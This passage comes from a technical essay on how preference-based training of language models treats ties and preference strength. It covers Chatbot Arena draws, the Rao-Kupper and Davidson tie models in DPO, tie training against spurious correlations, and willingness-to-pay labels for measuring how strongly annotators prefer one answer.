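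FIFA has ranked national football teams with an Elo-type system since 2018. Szczecinski and Roatis (2022), in *FIFA ranking*, analysed 2,964 FIFA matches and found that modelling draws explicitly and allowing for home advantage together notably improved predictions. FIFA awards 0.75 to the winner of a penalty shootout and 0.5 to the loser. These scores add up to more than one, and FIFA has not specified a model of the game that would justify them.

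Microsoft's TrueSkill, built to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service, uses Thurstone's Gaussian noise with a threshold instead. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, call the threshold a draw margin, $\varepsilon$, and set it from the share of games that end in draws:

$$P(\text{draw}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_1+n_2}\,\beta}\right)-1,$$

where $\beta$ is the standard deviation of one player's performance, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of players on each side. If a quarter of one-on-one games are draws, $\varepsilon$ is $0.45\beta$. *TrueSkill*'s draw margin can also be learned from results, as *Extensions to the core model* explains.

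TrueSkill depends heavily on the idea that a draw indicates an even match. It chooses opponents by how likely they are to draw. Herbrich and colleagues also tested it by checking whether draws in Halo 2 fell mostly among the matches it had rated as closest. It did better than Elo on this test in one-on-one games and free-for-alls, but worse in games between small teams.

### Draws between chatbots

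On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one or neither. The votes are used to rank models on a leaderboard, where a tie usually counts as half a win for each. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a tie means that the two models are equally able.

They used three collections of votes from the site: 106,000 battles between 55 text models, 24,000 between 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 between 17 models that interpret images. Draws made up 30 to 40% of each collection. The researchers went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They tested Elo, Bradley-Terry, TrueSkill and Glicko-2, which resembles Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. For Elo, Bradley-Terry and Glicko-2, which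 have no built-in draw margin, they predicted a draw whenever the two expected scores were close enough.

Then they ran everything again without updating the ratings after draws. Predictions improved, even though draws still counted in the test. The average relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from using less data. The absolute gains were small. On the image battles, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.96% to 47.46%.

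To find out what draws depend on, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Battles were 1.37 times as likely to end in a draw on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were slightly rarer only in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, with risk ratios between 0.89 and 0.96.

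This last result is weaker evidence against the usual tie models than it seems, because chatbots on the site are often close in strength. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that in a larger set of Arena votes, the stronger chatbot won 66.7% of the votes with a winner, counting only pairs at least 20 rating points apart. Suppose equally strong chatbots tie 35% of the time. At odds of two to one, Davidson's model predicts ties 34% of the time, and Rao and Kupper's predicts 32%. A nearly flat relationship is therefore roughly what one should expect over gaps of this size.

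The study also doesn't show that tied answers differ in quality, because it rates models, and each rating averages over many prompts. If a strong model and a weak one both say that Paris is the capital of France, a voter who calls a draw has judged the two answers correctly, even though the vote tells us almost nothing about which model is better. A reward model scores answers, so this tie is a valid label for training it. Tang and colleagues explain ties by saying that both models succeed on easy prompts, which implies that many tied answers are equally good.

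*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) lets the frequency of ties depend on the prompt. For each prompt, it predicts a separate set of model strengths and a Rao-Kupper tie parameter, which can be larger for an arithmetic problem than for a poem.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead lets ties depend on the pair of models. It uses 1.37 million Arena votes, 20.4% of them ties, on 3,455 pairs drawn from 129 chatbots. A single tie parameter for all pairs fitted poorly, so the paper gives each chatbot its own set of tie parameters and adds the two chatbots' contributions for each pair. On the data used for fitting, the richest version cut the typical error in the number of ties per pair from 103.5 to 16.8 for the Rao-Kupper model and from 109.8 to 17.2 for the Davidson model.

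Much of that improvement was overfitting. On the held-out tenth of the data, the Rao-Kupper version with the most factors had an error of 66.4, hardly better than the 67.4 of the single-parameter model. A version with half as many factors did much better, at 32.1. So some pairs of chatbots do tie more often than their strengths would predict, perhaps because they write similar answers.

The two classical models performed almost equally well on these votes from real judges, with an average loss per vote of 1.0095 for Rao-Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson. The treatment of ties also made little difference to the leaderboard. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 30 statistical models, including Bradley-Terry with ties dropped or split, and even the two least similar rankings put about 98% of chatbot pairs in the same order.

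### Why people decline to choose

The Arena has two buttons for voters who don't pick a winner, one for "tie" and one for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". These add up to 35.7%, which suggests that the draws that make up 30 to 40% of Tang and colleagues' data include both kinds.

They are different judgments. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suppose that a voter has a threshold $r$ for an acceptable answer, and rejects both when

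$$\max(q_A,q_B) < r,$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the qualities the voter perceives. If $r$ is 5, answers worth 1 and 4 are both bad, but one is much better than the other. Treating the vote as a tie would pull their scores together for no good reason.

The threshold also moves over time. For the same two unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The trend was similar when the researchers tracked individual voters over time, so stricter people joining the site can't fully explain it. A developer who counts both kinds of vote as ties would see ties becoming more common and might wrongly infer that the models were getting more alike.

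A reward gap can't represent a verdict of "both are bad", because that verdict also depends on how good the answers are. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* adds an imaginary third, "bad" model whose strength is fixed at zero. The lower the two real models score, the more likely voters are to reject both. This gives the scale a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

Sometimes a judge sees a clear difference between two answers but cannot say which is better. Suppose someone whose father has just died asks a chatbot for help. One answer is warm but says little about what to do, and the other is a clear list of the offices to notify. A judge may find each answer much better than the other in one respect and have no way to weigh warmth against usefulness. Drago and colleagues wanted a label for this situation that was separate from indifference.

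Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotations record no preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one annotator scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as responses given without a preference. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

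The researchers had selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent and assigned the categories themselves from the content, so the count of 25 doesn't show that most annotations are empty. The annotators also rated single answers, so the study doesn't show how often people without a preference would press a tie button. Still, the "Hello" case is easy to extend to comparisons. Someone shown two such greetings might choose the first today, choose the second tomorrow, and call a tie the day after.

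Treating a tie as a reward gap of zero can be harmless or harmful, depending on the prompt. If nobody cares which greeting a chatbot uses, a gap of zero is a fair summary of what people want. But an annotator may report a tie because they have no view on a moral question that other people care about deeply, and that tie is no evidence that the two answers are equally good.

Annotators may also choose a tie because it is the quickest way to finish a dull task. Ghafouri and colleagues consider carelessness as an explanation for their findings, but report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. Some ties are surely careless, though, and these would occur even when one answer is far better. Davidson's model, with its slower decline in ties, could therefore appear to fit a group of annotators when some of them were not reading the answers.

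Estimating each annotator's reliability helps only partly. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rating gap by a number for each annotator that measures how closely their votes track the overall ranking. It scores a tie as ½, so someone who always presses "tie" gets a value of zero. Someone who picks winners by coin toss gets about zero, and so would a conscientious annotator who happened to see only evenly matched answers.

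### Four hundred cups of coffee

Even a careful judge with a definite preference will call some unequal things equal. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) gave an example that became standard. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube's worth of sugar, and each of the others contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so the drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

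Indifference of this kind is not transitive, because A can tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C. Economic theory had usually assumed that it was. Luce proposed the semiorder, in which each option has a value and a person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than some threshold. Psychologists had been measuring such thresholds since the nineteenth century. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes Weber's law of 1834, under which the smallest noticeable change is proportional to the amount already there, so an extra pinch of sugar is harder to detect in the sweeter cups.

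A semiorder contains no cycles, and a model with one score per answer and a threshold can represent it. The Rao-Kupper model is a noisy version of such a model. With $\nu=3$ and five answers spaced 0.5 apart, a tie is the most common result between neighbouring answers, at 48%, but the best answer beats the worst 71% of the time. TrueSkill also has a threshold, called the draw margin. Herbrich and colleagues point out that if the first team draws with the second and the second with the third, their model records a three-way draw, even when the first and third teams' performances differ by more than the draw margin.

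If a developer takes each tie to mean exact equality, a long chain of ties would force the first and last cups to have the same score, because equality is transitive. This is a reason not to combine ties into larger groups of "equally good" answers as a way to get more training pairs from the same labels.

### Improving one of the answers

A small improvement to one answer can test whether two tied answers are equally good. Suppose a judge calls answers A and B a tie. Correcting a minor factual slip in A produces A⁺, which the judge prefers to A. If A and B were exactly equal, the judge must also prefer A⁺ to B, so if the judge still can't choose between A⁺ and B, the original answers were not equal.

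If A⁺, a slightly improved version of A, still ties with B, the judge may be unable to detect a small difference between the answers or unable to weigh their different strengths. Suppose the judge notices only differences larger than $\varepsilon$. B might have been better than A by almost $\varepsilon$, so a small improvement could leave the tie in place. But an improvement of more than $2\varepsilon$ must put A⁺ ahead by more than $\varepsilon$ and break the tie. The two answers to the grieving user could stay tied through a much larger improvement, because a more complete list of offices doesn't help the judge decide how much warmth is worth.

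| Reason for the tie | Difference in quality | What happens when A improves |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | None | A wins after any noticeable improvement |
| Difference too small to notice | At most $\varepsilon$ | A wins once the improvement exceeds $2\varepsilon$ |
| Both bad | Any size | No change until A becomes acceptable |
| Merits hard to compare | No agreed measure | The tie may survive a large improvement |
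| No opinion | Unknown | Verdicts go on varying from one occasion to the next |
| Low effort | Any size | The tie remains, whatever the improvement |

Real judgments are noisy, so one verdict on each pair can't show whether a tie means the answers are equally good. For a Rao-Kupper judge with $\nu=3$, improving one of two equal answers by a full point on the reward scale only lowers the chance of a tie from 50% to 42%. Telling those rates apart reliably takes several hundred judgments of the original pair and several hundred of the improved one. That is too many for every pair in a training set, but a developer could collect that many for a sample of prompts. It would be cheaper to give annotators separate buttons for "equally good", "both bad" and "can't decide", though annotators who aren't reading the answers won't report that.

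## Does training on ties improve the model?

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses both pull the reward gap between tied responses towards zero, whatever the annotator meant by the tie. In experiments since 2024, language models trained with these losses have matched or beaten models trained with ordinary DPO on data without ties. The reason is less clear. Part of the benefit comes from keeping the model close to its starting point, and some gains appeared even when the training data contained no ties.

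### How wins and ties move the reward gap

The size of each DPO update depends on the implicit reward gap $d$ between the first answer and the second. Chen and colleagues worked out the factor that multiplies the update in their two variants, DPO-RK (with Rao and Kupper's model) and DPO-D (with Davidson's). When the first answer wins, the factors are

$$\text{DPO: } \sigma(-d), \qquad \text{DPO-RK: } \sigma(\alpha-d), \qquad \text{DPO-D: } \frac{e^{-d}+\nu e^{-d/2}}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}} .$$

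For a tie, they are

$$\text{DPO-RK: } \sigma(\alpha-d)-\sigma(\alpha+d), \qquad \text{DPO-D: } \frac{e^{-d}+\nu e^{-d/2}}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}-\frac12 .$$

A positive factor raises $d$ and a negative one lowers it. The table uses Chen and colleagues' settings, $\nu=3$ for Rao-Kupper and $\nu=1$ for Davidson. The last column shows the average of the two updates ordinary DPO makes when a tied pair enters the data twice, once with each answer as the winner.

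| Gap | Win, DPO | Win, DPO-RK | Win, DPO-D | Tie, DPO-RK | Tie, DPO-D | Tie, DPO with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.37 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.67 | −0.23 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.94 | −0.38 | −0.48 |

Training on a win always widens the reward gap between the two responses, but the effect weakens as the gap grows. Training on a tie pulls the gap back toward zero, more strongly the larger the gap, and has no effect when the gap is already zero. Ordinary DPO can produce the same pull if the labels on tied pairs are balanced, with each response marked as the winner equally often. If the developer marks only one response in a tied pair as the winner, DPO widens the gap from zero with an update weighted by a factor of 0.50, exactly as it would for a real win.

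When DPO training starts, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the implicit gap is zero for every pair. The policy therefore already fits every tie as well as possible, and ties have no effect until the wins have changed the policy. A gap of zero means that the policy has kept the reference model's ratio between the two answers. If the reference model writes A ten times as often as B, a tie between them trains the policy to keep that ratio, not to write both equally often.

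### Translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues first tested their variants on translation from Chinese and French into English. BLOOMZ-mt, a language model with 7 billion parameters, wrote several translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one, scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French.

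For summarization, the researchers used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries and a winner for each pair. The labels did not mark ties, so they trained a model on all the pairs with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap for each post as a tie. This labeled 15.3% of the pairs as ties.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* compares models trained with a range of values for the penalty constant $\beta$, measuring their quality at each distance (KL divergence) from the reference model. Raising $\beta$ keeps any model closer to the reference, so the comparison at equal distance is the informative one. Giving ordinary DPO the tied pairs, with the marginally better answer as the winner, lowered quality at almost every distance and kept the models closer to the reference. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same pairs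 labelled as ties, reached about the same quality as DPO without ties while staying closer to the reference, and they scored higher than DPO at a given distance.

To explain why ties hold the model back, Chen and colleagues use a known result about the best possible DPO policy $\pi^*$. If judges prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\gamma$, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta} .$$

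If we assume $\gamma = 0.5$ for a tie, the last factor is 1 and the ratio equals the reference model's. The exponent magnifies small preferences, so with $\beta = 0.1$, a 60% preference multiplies the ratio by 58.

In the translation tests half the pairs were ties, so the best policy would keep the reference model's ratio on half the training data. The formula explains the shorter distance but not the loss of quality, since a perfectly flexible policy could keep that ratio on the tied pairs and still learn everything from the clear ones. A real model uses the same parameters for both, and in these tests the tied pairs were also labelled with a winner even though the two translations hardly differed in quality. In one run on the Chinese data, the gaps on tied pairs barely changed, the gaps on clear pairs grew far less than they had without ties, and the gradient factors stayed high throughout.

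Chen and colleagues then measured the gaps on new Chinese-English pairs that they had not used in training. These are the results for $\beta=0.1$:

| Training | Mean gap on clear pairs | Standard deviation of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, ties added as wins | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| DPO-D, with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs was overconfident about near-equal translations, giving most of them a predicted preference close to 0% or 100%. Adding the ties as wins shrank the gaps on both clear and tied pairs by roughly a factor of three, much as regularization would. The two tie losses shrank the gaps on tied pairs far more than those on clear pairs, which is the best evidence that a tie model does more than regularize.

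A second measurement separates the effect of adding tied pairs from the effect of the tie loss. The researchers used the gaps to classify new pairs as clear or tied under the Rao-Kupper model. Accuracy was 60.1% for DPO without ties, 67.0% for DPO with ties added as wins, and 73.1% for DPO-RK. So roughly half of the improvement came from adding the tied pairs, even mislabelled as wins, and the other half came from the tie loss. Under the Davidson model's rule, the figures were 65.3%, 71.0% and 73.8%, and two-thirds of the improvement came from adding the pairs. Both comparisons slightly favour the tie losses, because each loss trained its model to suit the rule that was then used to classify the pairs.

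Better classification doesn't make better translations, and the quality scores also have a weakness. The researchers used BLEURT both to choose the translation pairs and to grade the finished models, so any quirk in its scoring would have counted as quality both times. They graded the summaries with another program, PairRM, because it agreed well with GPT-4 and cost less.

### Ties that protect correct answers

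In the final version of the work, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Chen and colleagues report that their variants beat ordinary DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. The earlier tests had shown equal quality at a shorter distance from the reference model.

Chen and colleagues' second test of Chinese-English translation defined ties differently. Two translations were tied if different metrics ranked them in different orders, and the tie variants did better on every metric. These ties are closer to pairs that are hard to compare than to pairs a judge can't tell apart, because one translation may be more fluent and the other more faithful.

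For mathematics, Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that already solved 70.9% of the test problems in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The model wrote eight answers to each training problem. If all eight were correct, two picked at random became a tied pair. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement over DPO to better "preservation of correctness".

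This explanation fits the gradients well. If the model always solves a problem, there is no wrong answer to pair with a right one, so DPO can't train on that problem, and training on other problems can damage the model's performance on it. Adding a tie between two correct solutions penalizes changes in their relative probabilities. The benefit is still regularization, but it applies to the problems where the model's performance has the furthest to fall. A tie loss may not be the best way to get this benefit, since a developer could also add ordinary training on the correct solutions.

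### Ties with the ordinary loss

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, found that adding ties to ordinary DPO can help, even without a tie model. Chen and colleagues labelled their ties differently and were testing for something else, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one.

Moya and colleagues were interested in features that correlate with winning but have nothing to do with quality. For example, if the answers annotators prefer also tend to be long, DPO may teach a model to write long answers. Their remedy, described in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, keeps the loss function the same but collects pairs of equally good answers and adds them to the training set as ordinary comparisons, either once with a random winner or twice, once in each direction.

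Their theory covers a simple policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. As long as the gaps are small, DPO moves the weights away from the reference model's by approximately

$$\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in features between winner and loser, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products of those differences. Take one feature for quality and one for length, and suppose that they are uncorrelated. The weight on length is then $2\mu_s/(\beta\,\Sigma_{ss})$, where $\mu_s$ is the average difference in length and $\Sigma_{ss}$ the average squared difference. It is above zero whenever winners are longer on average. If length and quality are correlated, length can gain weight even without such an average difference.

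Suppose the developer now adds as many ties as there are clear pairs, each between two equally good answers whose lengths differ as much as in the clear pairs. With balanced labels, the length differences in the ties cancel out, so the average $\mu_s$ halves. The average squared difference stays the same because squares don't cancel, so the weight on length halves. The tied answers don't differ in quality, so both averages for quality halve and its weight is unchanged. Doubling $\beta$ would have halved both weights. Unlike a general penalty, ties act only on the features in which tied answers differ.

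In the accompanying experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, had to choose between two hotels for a user. According to the post on tie training, better-rated hotels in the training data tended to have particular street numbers. The researchers then tested the model on data where that correlation was absent or reversed. The model trained with ordinary DPO did poorly because it had learned to use the street numbers, while the one trained with ties did much better. Moya and colleagues report that training with ties did not reduce accuracy on data like the training set.

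In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the labels on tied pairs followed BLEURT scores rather than being balanced, so if BLEURT gave slightly higher scores to long translations, training on those pairs would have reinforced a preference for length. BLEURT also graded the models, so relying on its quirks would not have lowered their scores. Moya and colleagues tested their model in conditions where such habits hurt performance. Both results can be right. In practice, a developer who adds ties to ordinary DPO should not let a near-arbitrary score decide the winner of a tied pair.

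Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* that close pairs in general should not be discarded as noise, because they contain useful information even though they can destabilise training with preference losses.

### Gains without any ties

DPO-RK also changes how the model learns from wins. The threshold acts as a margin, so DPO-RK's factor for a win is larger than DPO's at every gap. Some of its advantage over DPO could therefore come from this change rather than from training on ties, and two other studies suggest that it does.

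In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B with what amounts to DPO-RK with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 1.10, at which two equally good answers tie 24% of the time. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and other qualities. Answers with the same overall score counted as tied. In one example, both answers correctly say that Ninette de Valois was a ballet dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5. The version of UltraFeedback commonly used for DPO still lists one as the winner.

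Guo and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 pairs with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties. They checked how often each trained model favoured the better answer in 1,500 new pairs without ties and in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Their method consistently did better than DPO. The comparison is fair even though their model can also predict a tie. With a threshold of 0.5, a tie is never the most likely outcome, so the test only checks which answer has the higher score.

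Their method also beat DPO on the training sets with no ties. Without ties, the tie term is never used, and the method is just DPO with a fixed margin of 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that the margin helps by allowing for noise in the labels. They may be right, but a win over DPO on data with 20% ties may then come partly from the margin, so it doesn't by itself show that the ties helped. A better measure is how much the method's lead over DPO grows as the share of ties increases.

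Liu and colleagues, whose theorem describes the bias from forced choices, had already proposed training on ties in 2024. They had AI judges mark the ties in a conventional dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. The judges found 847 ties in one version and 3,553 in another, or 0.5% and 2.2% of the pairs. Models trained with this method won 55.8% and 53.7% of comparisons with models trained by ordinary DPO. A few hundred ties among 160,000 pairs are unlikely to have made much difference to a language model, but the Rao-Kupper loss also applies its margin to every other pair.

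Liu and colleagues' other experiment used no tie labels. They corrected the predicted gap for the bias during training, which works like a margin that varies with the gap. With this correction, a model with 160 million parameters picked the preferred answer 60.4% of the time, up from 53.3%. This is not strong support for the theorem, because the bias never changes which answer scores higher. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, removing it would leave accuracy the same. The improvement must come from how the correction affects training when data is limited and the model is small, and this model was little better than chance without it.

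### Where a pull towards zero is not enough

Later work applies tie models in new settings but gives less direct evidence of their effect. The reward model in *Reward Lightning*, which scores generated videos, beat earlier ones by 11.0% and 14.7% in preference accuracy. Its architecture also differs from theirs, so the figures don't isolate the effect of its tie loss.

Its developers ran into a problem that a tie parameter can't solve. Their data included 12,000 pairs of a real and a generated video, with the real one as the winner. The two videos are easy to tell apart, but a win term never stops widening the gap between their scores, and the reward model learned to rely on superficial artefacts. It then became worse at judging pairs of similar videos. To cap the gap, the developers tracked the average gap on the close pairs. Once an easy pair's gap exceeded that average, the pair had no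 further effect on training.

Drago and colleagues argue that a tie shouldn't pull the gap between two options towards zero when the judge can't weigh one merit against another. Their model gives each option a separate value for every objective, such as speed and safety, and predicts four verdicts: first better, second better, equally good, or incomparable. With a single objective, it reduces to Davidson's model if the last two verdicts are both counted as ties. With two objectives, the options have a gap in value on each, and the chance of "incomparable" rises with the difference between the two gaps. Training on "equally good" pulls both gaps towards zero, while training on "incomparable" pushes them apart, so that one option gets the higher value for speed and the other for safety.

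The extra label makes training harder. "Incomparable" doesn't reveal which option is the fast one, so two opposite explanations fit it equally well. Drago and colleagues prove that if a model has two or more objectives and treats the four verdicts sensibly, its loss, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, cannot be convex in the score gaps between options. Training can therefore settle on a suboptimal solution.

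### Ties declared by people

None of the language models in these experiments were trained on ties labelled by people. The researchers instead identified ties using a translation metric, the gap between responses under another DPO model, GPT-4's scores or a check of the final answer, or set them by experimental design. Liu and colleagues call the lack of human-labelled ties the main limitation of their work, and attribute it to the scarcity of such datasets and the cost of labelling.

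Most of these rules select pairs that are close by some measure, and a tie loss is best suited to such pairs. Human ties are more mixed, and some, such as "both are bad" votes, can include pairs that differ greatly in quality. The gains from synthetic ties are therefore more likely to overstate than to understate what a developer would get from adding a single "tie" button.

An experiment with human ties would need at least four training runs on the same comparisons: DPO without the ties, DPO with balanced labels on the ties, DPO-RK without the ties, and DPO-RK with them. Researchers would have to repeat each run at several values of $\beta$, so that they could compare models at equal distances from the reference model, and have people judge the results. DPO-RK without the ties would show the effect of the margin alone. If DPO with balanced labels did as well as DPO-RK with ties, developers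 could get the benefit of ties without a tie model by entering each tied pair twice, once with each response preferred.

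## Can choices alone show how strong a preference is, and what else can?

A reward model trained only on winners and losers can learn about preference strength only from how reliably answers win. This requires an assumption about noise that the choices cannot confirm. Annotators can also state how strong a preference is, or reveal it through how long they take to decide.

### Winning often and winning by a lot

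A Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently judges pick one answer over the other. The noise in their choices sets the unit of the scale. If that noise is the same for every pair and every person, the gap also measures preference strength, because a larger difference in value then always produces a more lopsided vote.

How often people choose one answer over another can be a poor measure of how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of answers. In the first, one answer has a spelling mistake that everyone notices but few care about. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Usually each pair is compared only once, so there isn't even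 a frequency to measure.

Preference strength doesn't matter when a policy is free to give the best answer to every prompt, because the order of the answers is enough to identify the best one. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on learning from users who disagree, points out that without a penalty for leaving the reference model, two reward functions that rank the answers identically lead to the same policies. With the penalty, this is generally false. Strength also matters under uncertainty. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. The order of the three outcomes isn't enough to determine which action is better. Strength matters, too, when people disagree, and when improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse.

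### A majority with weak preferences

Suppose 60% of annotators think A is better by 1 unit, 40% think B is better by 4 units, and all of them vote for the answer they prefer. The votes give A a gap of $\log(60/40)$, or +0.41. But the average difference in value is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 4 = -1.0,$$

so on average B is better by a full unit.

Some noise in the votes would help. If each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with the units above as log-odds, A's lukewarm supporters vote for B 27% of the time, while B's supporters hardly ever vote for A. A's share falls to 45%, which gives a gap of −0.22. This identifies the right winner, but the gap is still far from −1.0. If the noise were half as large, A would be ahead again with 53%. Pooled votes therefore provide less information about preference strength as annotators become more consistent.

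Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove a general version of this. They put each user's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and let users choose by individual Bradley-Terry models, in which a number $k$ multiplies the difference in value. A larger $k$ means more consistent choices. They then ask how far the average value of a trained policy can fall below the best achievable average. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which the best average is at least

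$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

times what the method achieves, even with unlimited users. At $k=1$, where a user picks the best possible answer over the worst 73% of the time, this ratio is only 1.08. At $k=5$, where they do so 99% of the time, it is 2.5. These are worst cases, and an ordinary group of annotators may be much easier to satisfy. Gölz and colleagues also note that many repeated comparisons by one user would recover that user's values, up to a constant. Pooling single votes from different people is what loses the information.

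The claim that B is better on average depends on people using comparable units. If B's supporters just use bigger numbers, so that their 4 means what other people's 1 means, A is better on average by 0.2. Votes can't show which is the case. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting procedure satisfies a short list of basic fairness and efficiency conditions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) draws on later work that traced his result to the assumption that one person's values can't be compared with another's. If they can be compared, the average becomes a possible goal. A developer might still reject that goal because they think everyone's vote should count equally however strongly they feel, in which case A is the right answer and the vote was fine.

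### When comparisons cannot identify the better model

Whitfill and Slocum's main argument concerns a single person whose judgments contain no errors. One language model might give a better answer to a medical question, while another writes a better poem on request. Two developers could agree on both judgments but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons of answers to the same prompt would be identical, however many they made, so any training method that uses only these comparisons must give both developers the same model, which would be wrong for one of them.

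A defender of the Bradley-Terry model could use the equal-noise assumption to argue that, because real labels are noisy, the developers' frequencies would differ with enough repeated labels. The spelling example puts that assumption in doubt. The theorem therefore shows that a developer must either assume something about noise or collect different data, but it doesn't show how much harm the usual assumption does. The trade-offs involved do occur, though. During a DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, even as the overall loss fell.

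### Asking people for a price

Their remedy is willingness to pay, a standard tool of experimental economics. Labelers said how much they would pay, from one fixed budget for all prompts, to replace the worse answer with the better one. Unlike ratings, amounts of money can be compared as ratios. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, but an answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1.

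Five labelers provided more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They reported that naming a price took 6 to 10% longer than just choosing. In one pair, priced high at 6.34, the user had asked about common data structures, and the worse answer was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair priced at 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, one a little more formally.

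Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's prices by their standard deviation to put all labelers on the same scale. This stops a labeler who names large sums from dominating. It also makes preferences comparable across labelers by assuming that everyone's are equally strong overall, an assumption the data can't support.

They then trained a variant of DPO to make its implicit reward gaps match the prices. On new pairs, its squared error in predicting prices was 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. Some of that difference may be due to scale, since only the variant learned to predict amounts in these units. They also report that the prices are more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That evidence is weak at best, because the model's logistic distribution describes noise around the gap for one pair, whereas the prices come from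 thousands of pairs with different gaps.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which whole model they preferred. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. (They add up to more than 100% because either result counted as correct when the labeler was indifferent.)

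With full training of Mistral-7B, the benefit was smaller. The model trained with prices favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of pairs, compared with 51.1% for the model trained without them. When each pair was weighted by its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained with prices did worse on purely stylistic differences, at 55.6% against 66.7%, as expected if it gave up small improvements for large ones. Its win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, was 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary DPO.

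The labelers didn't pay real money, and people may spend imaginary money more freely than their own. The method also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a labeler no matter how much they have already spent.

### The case for comparing

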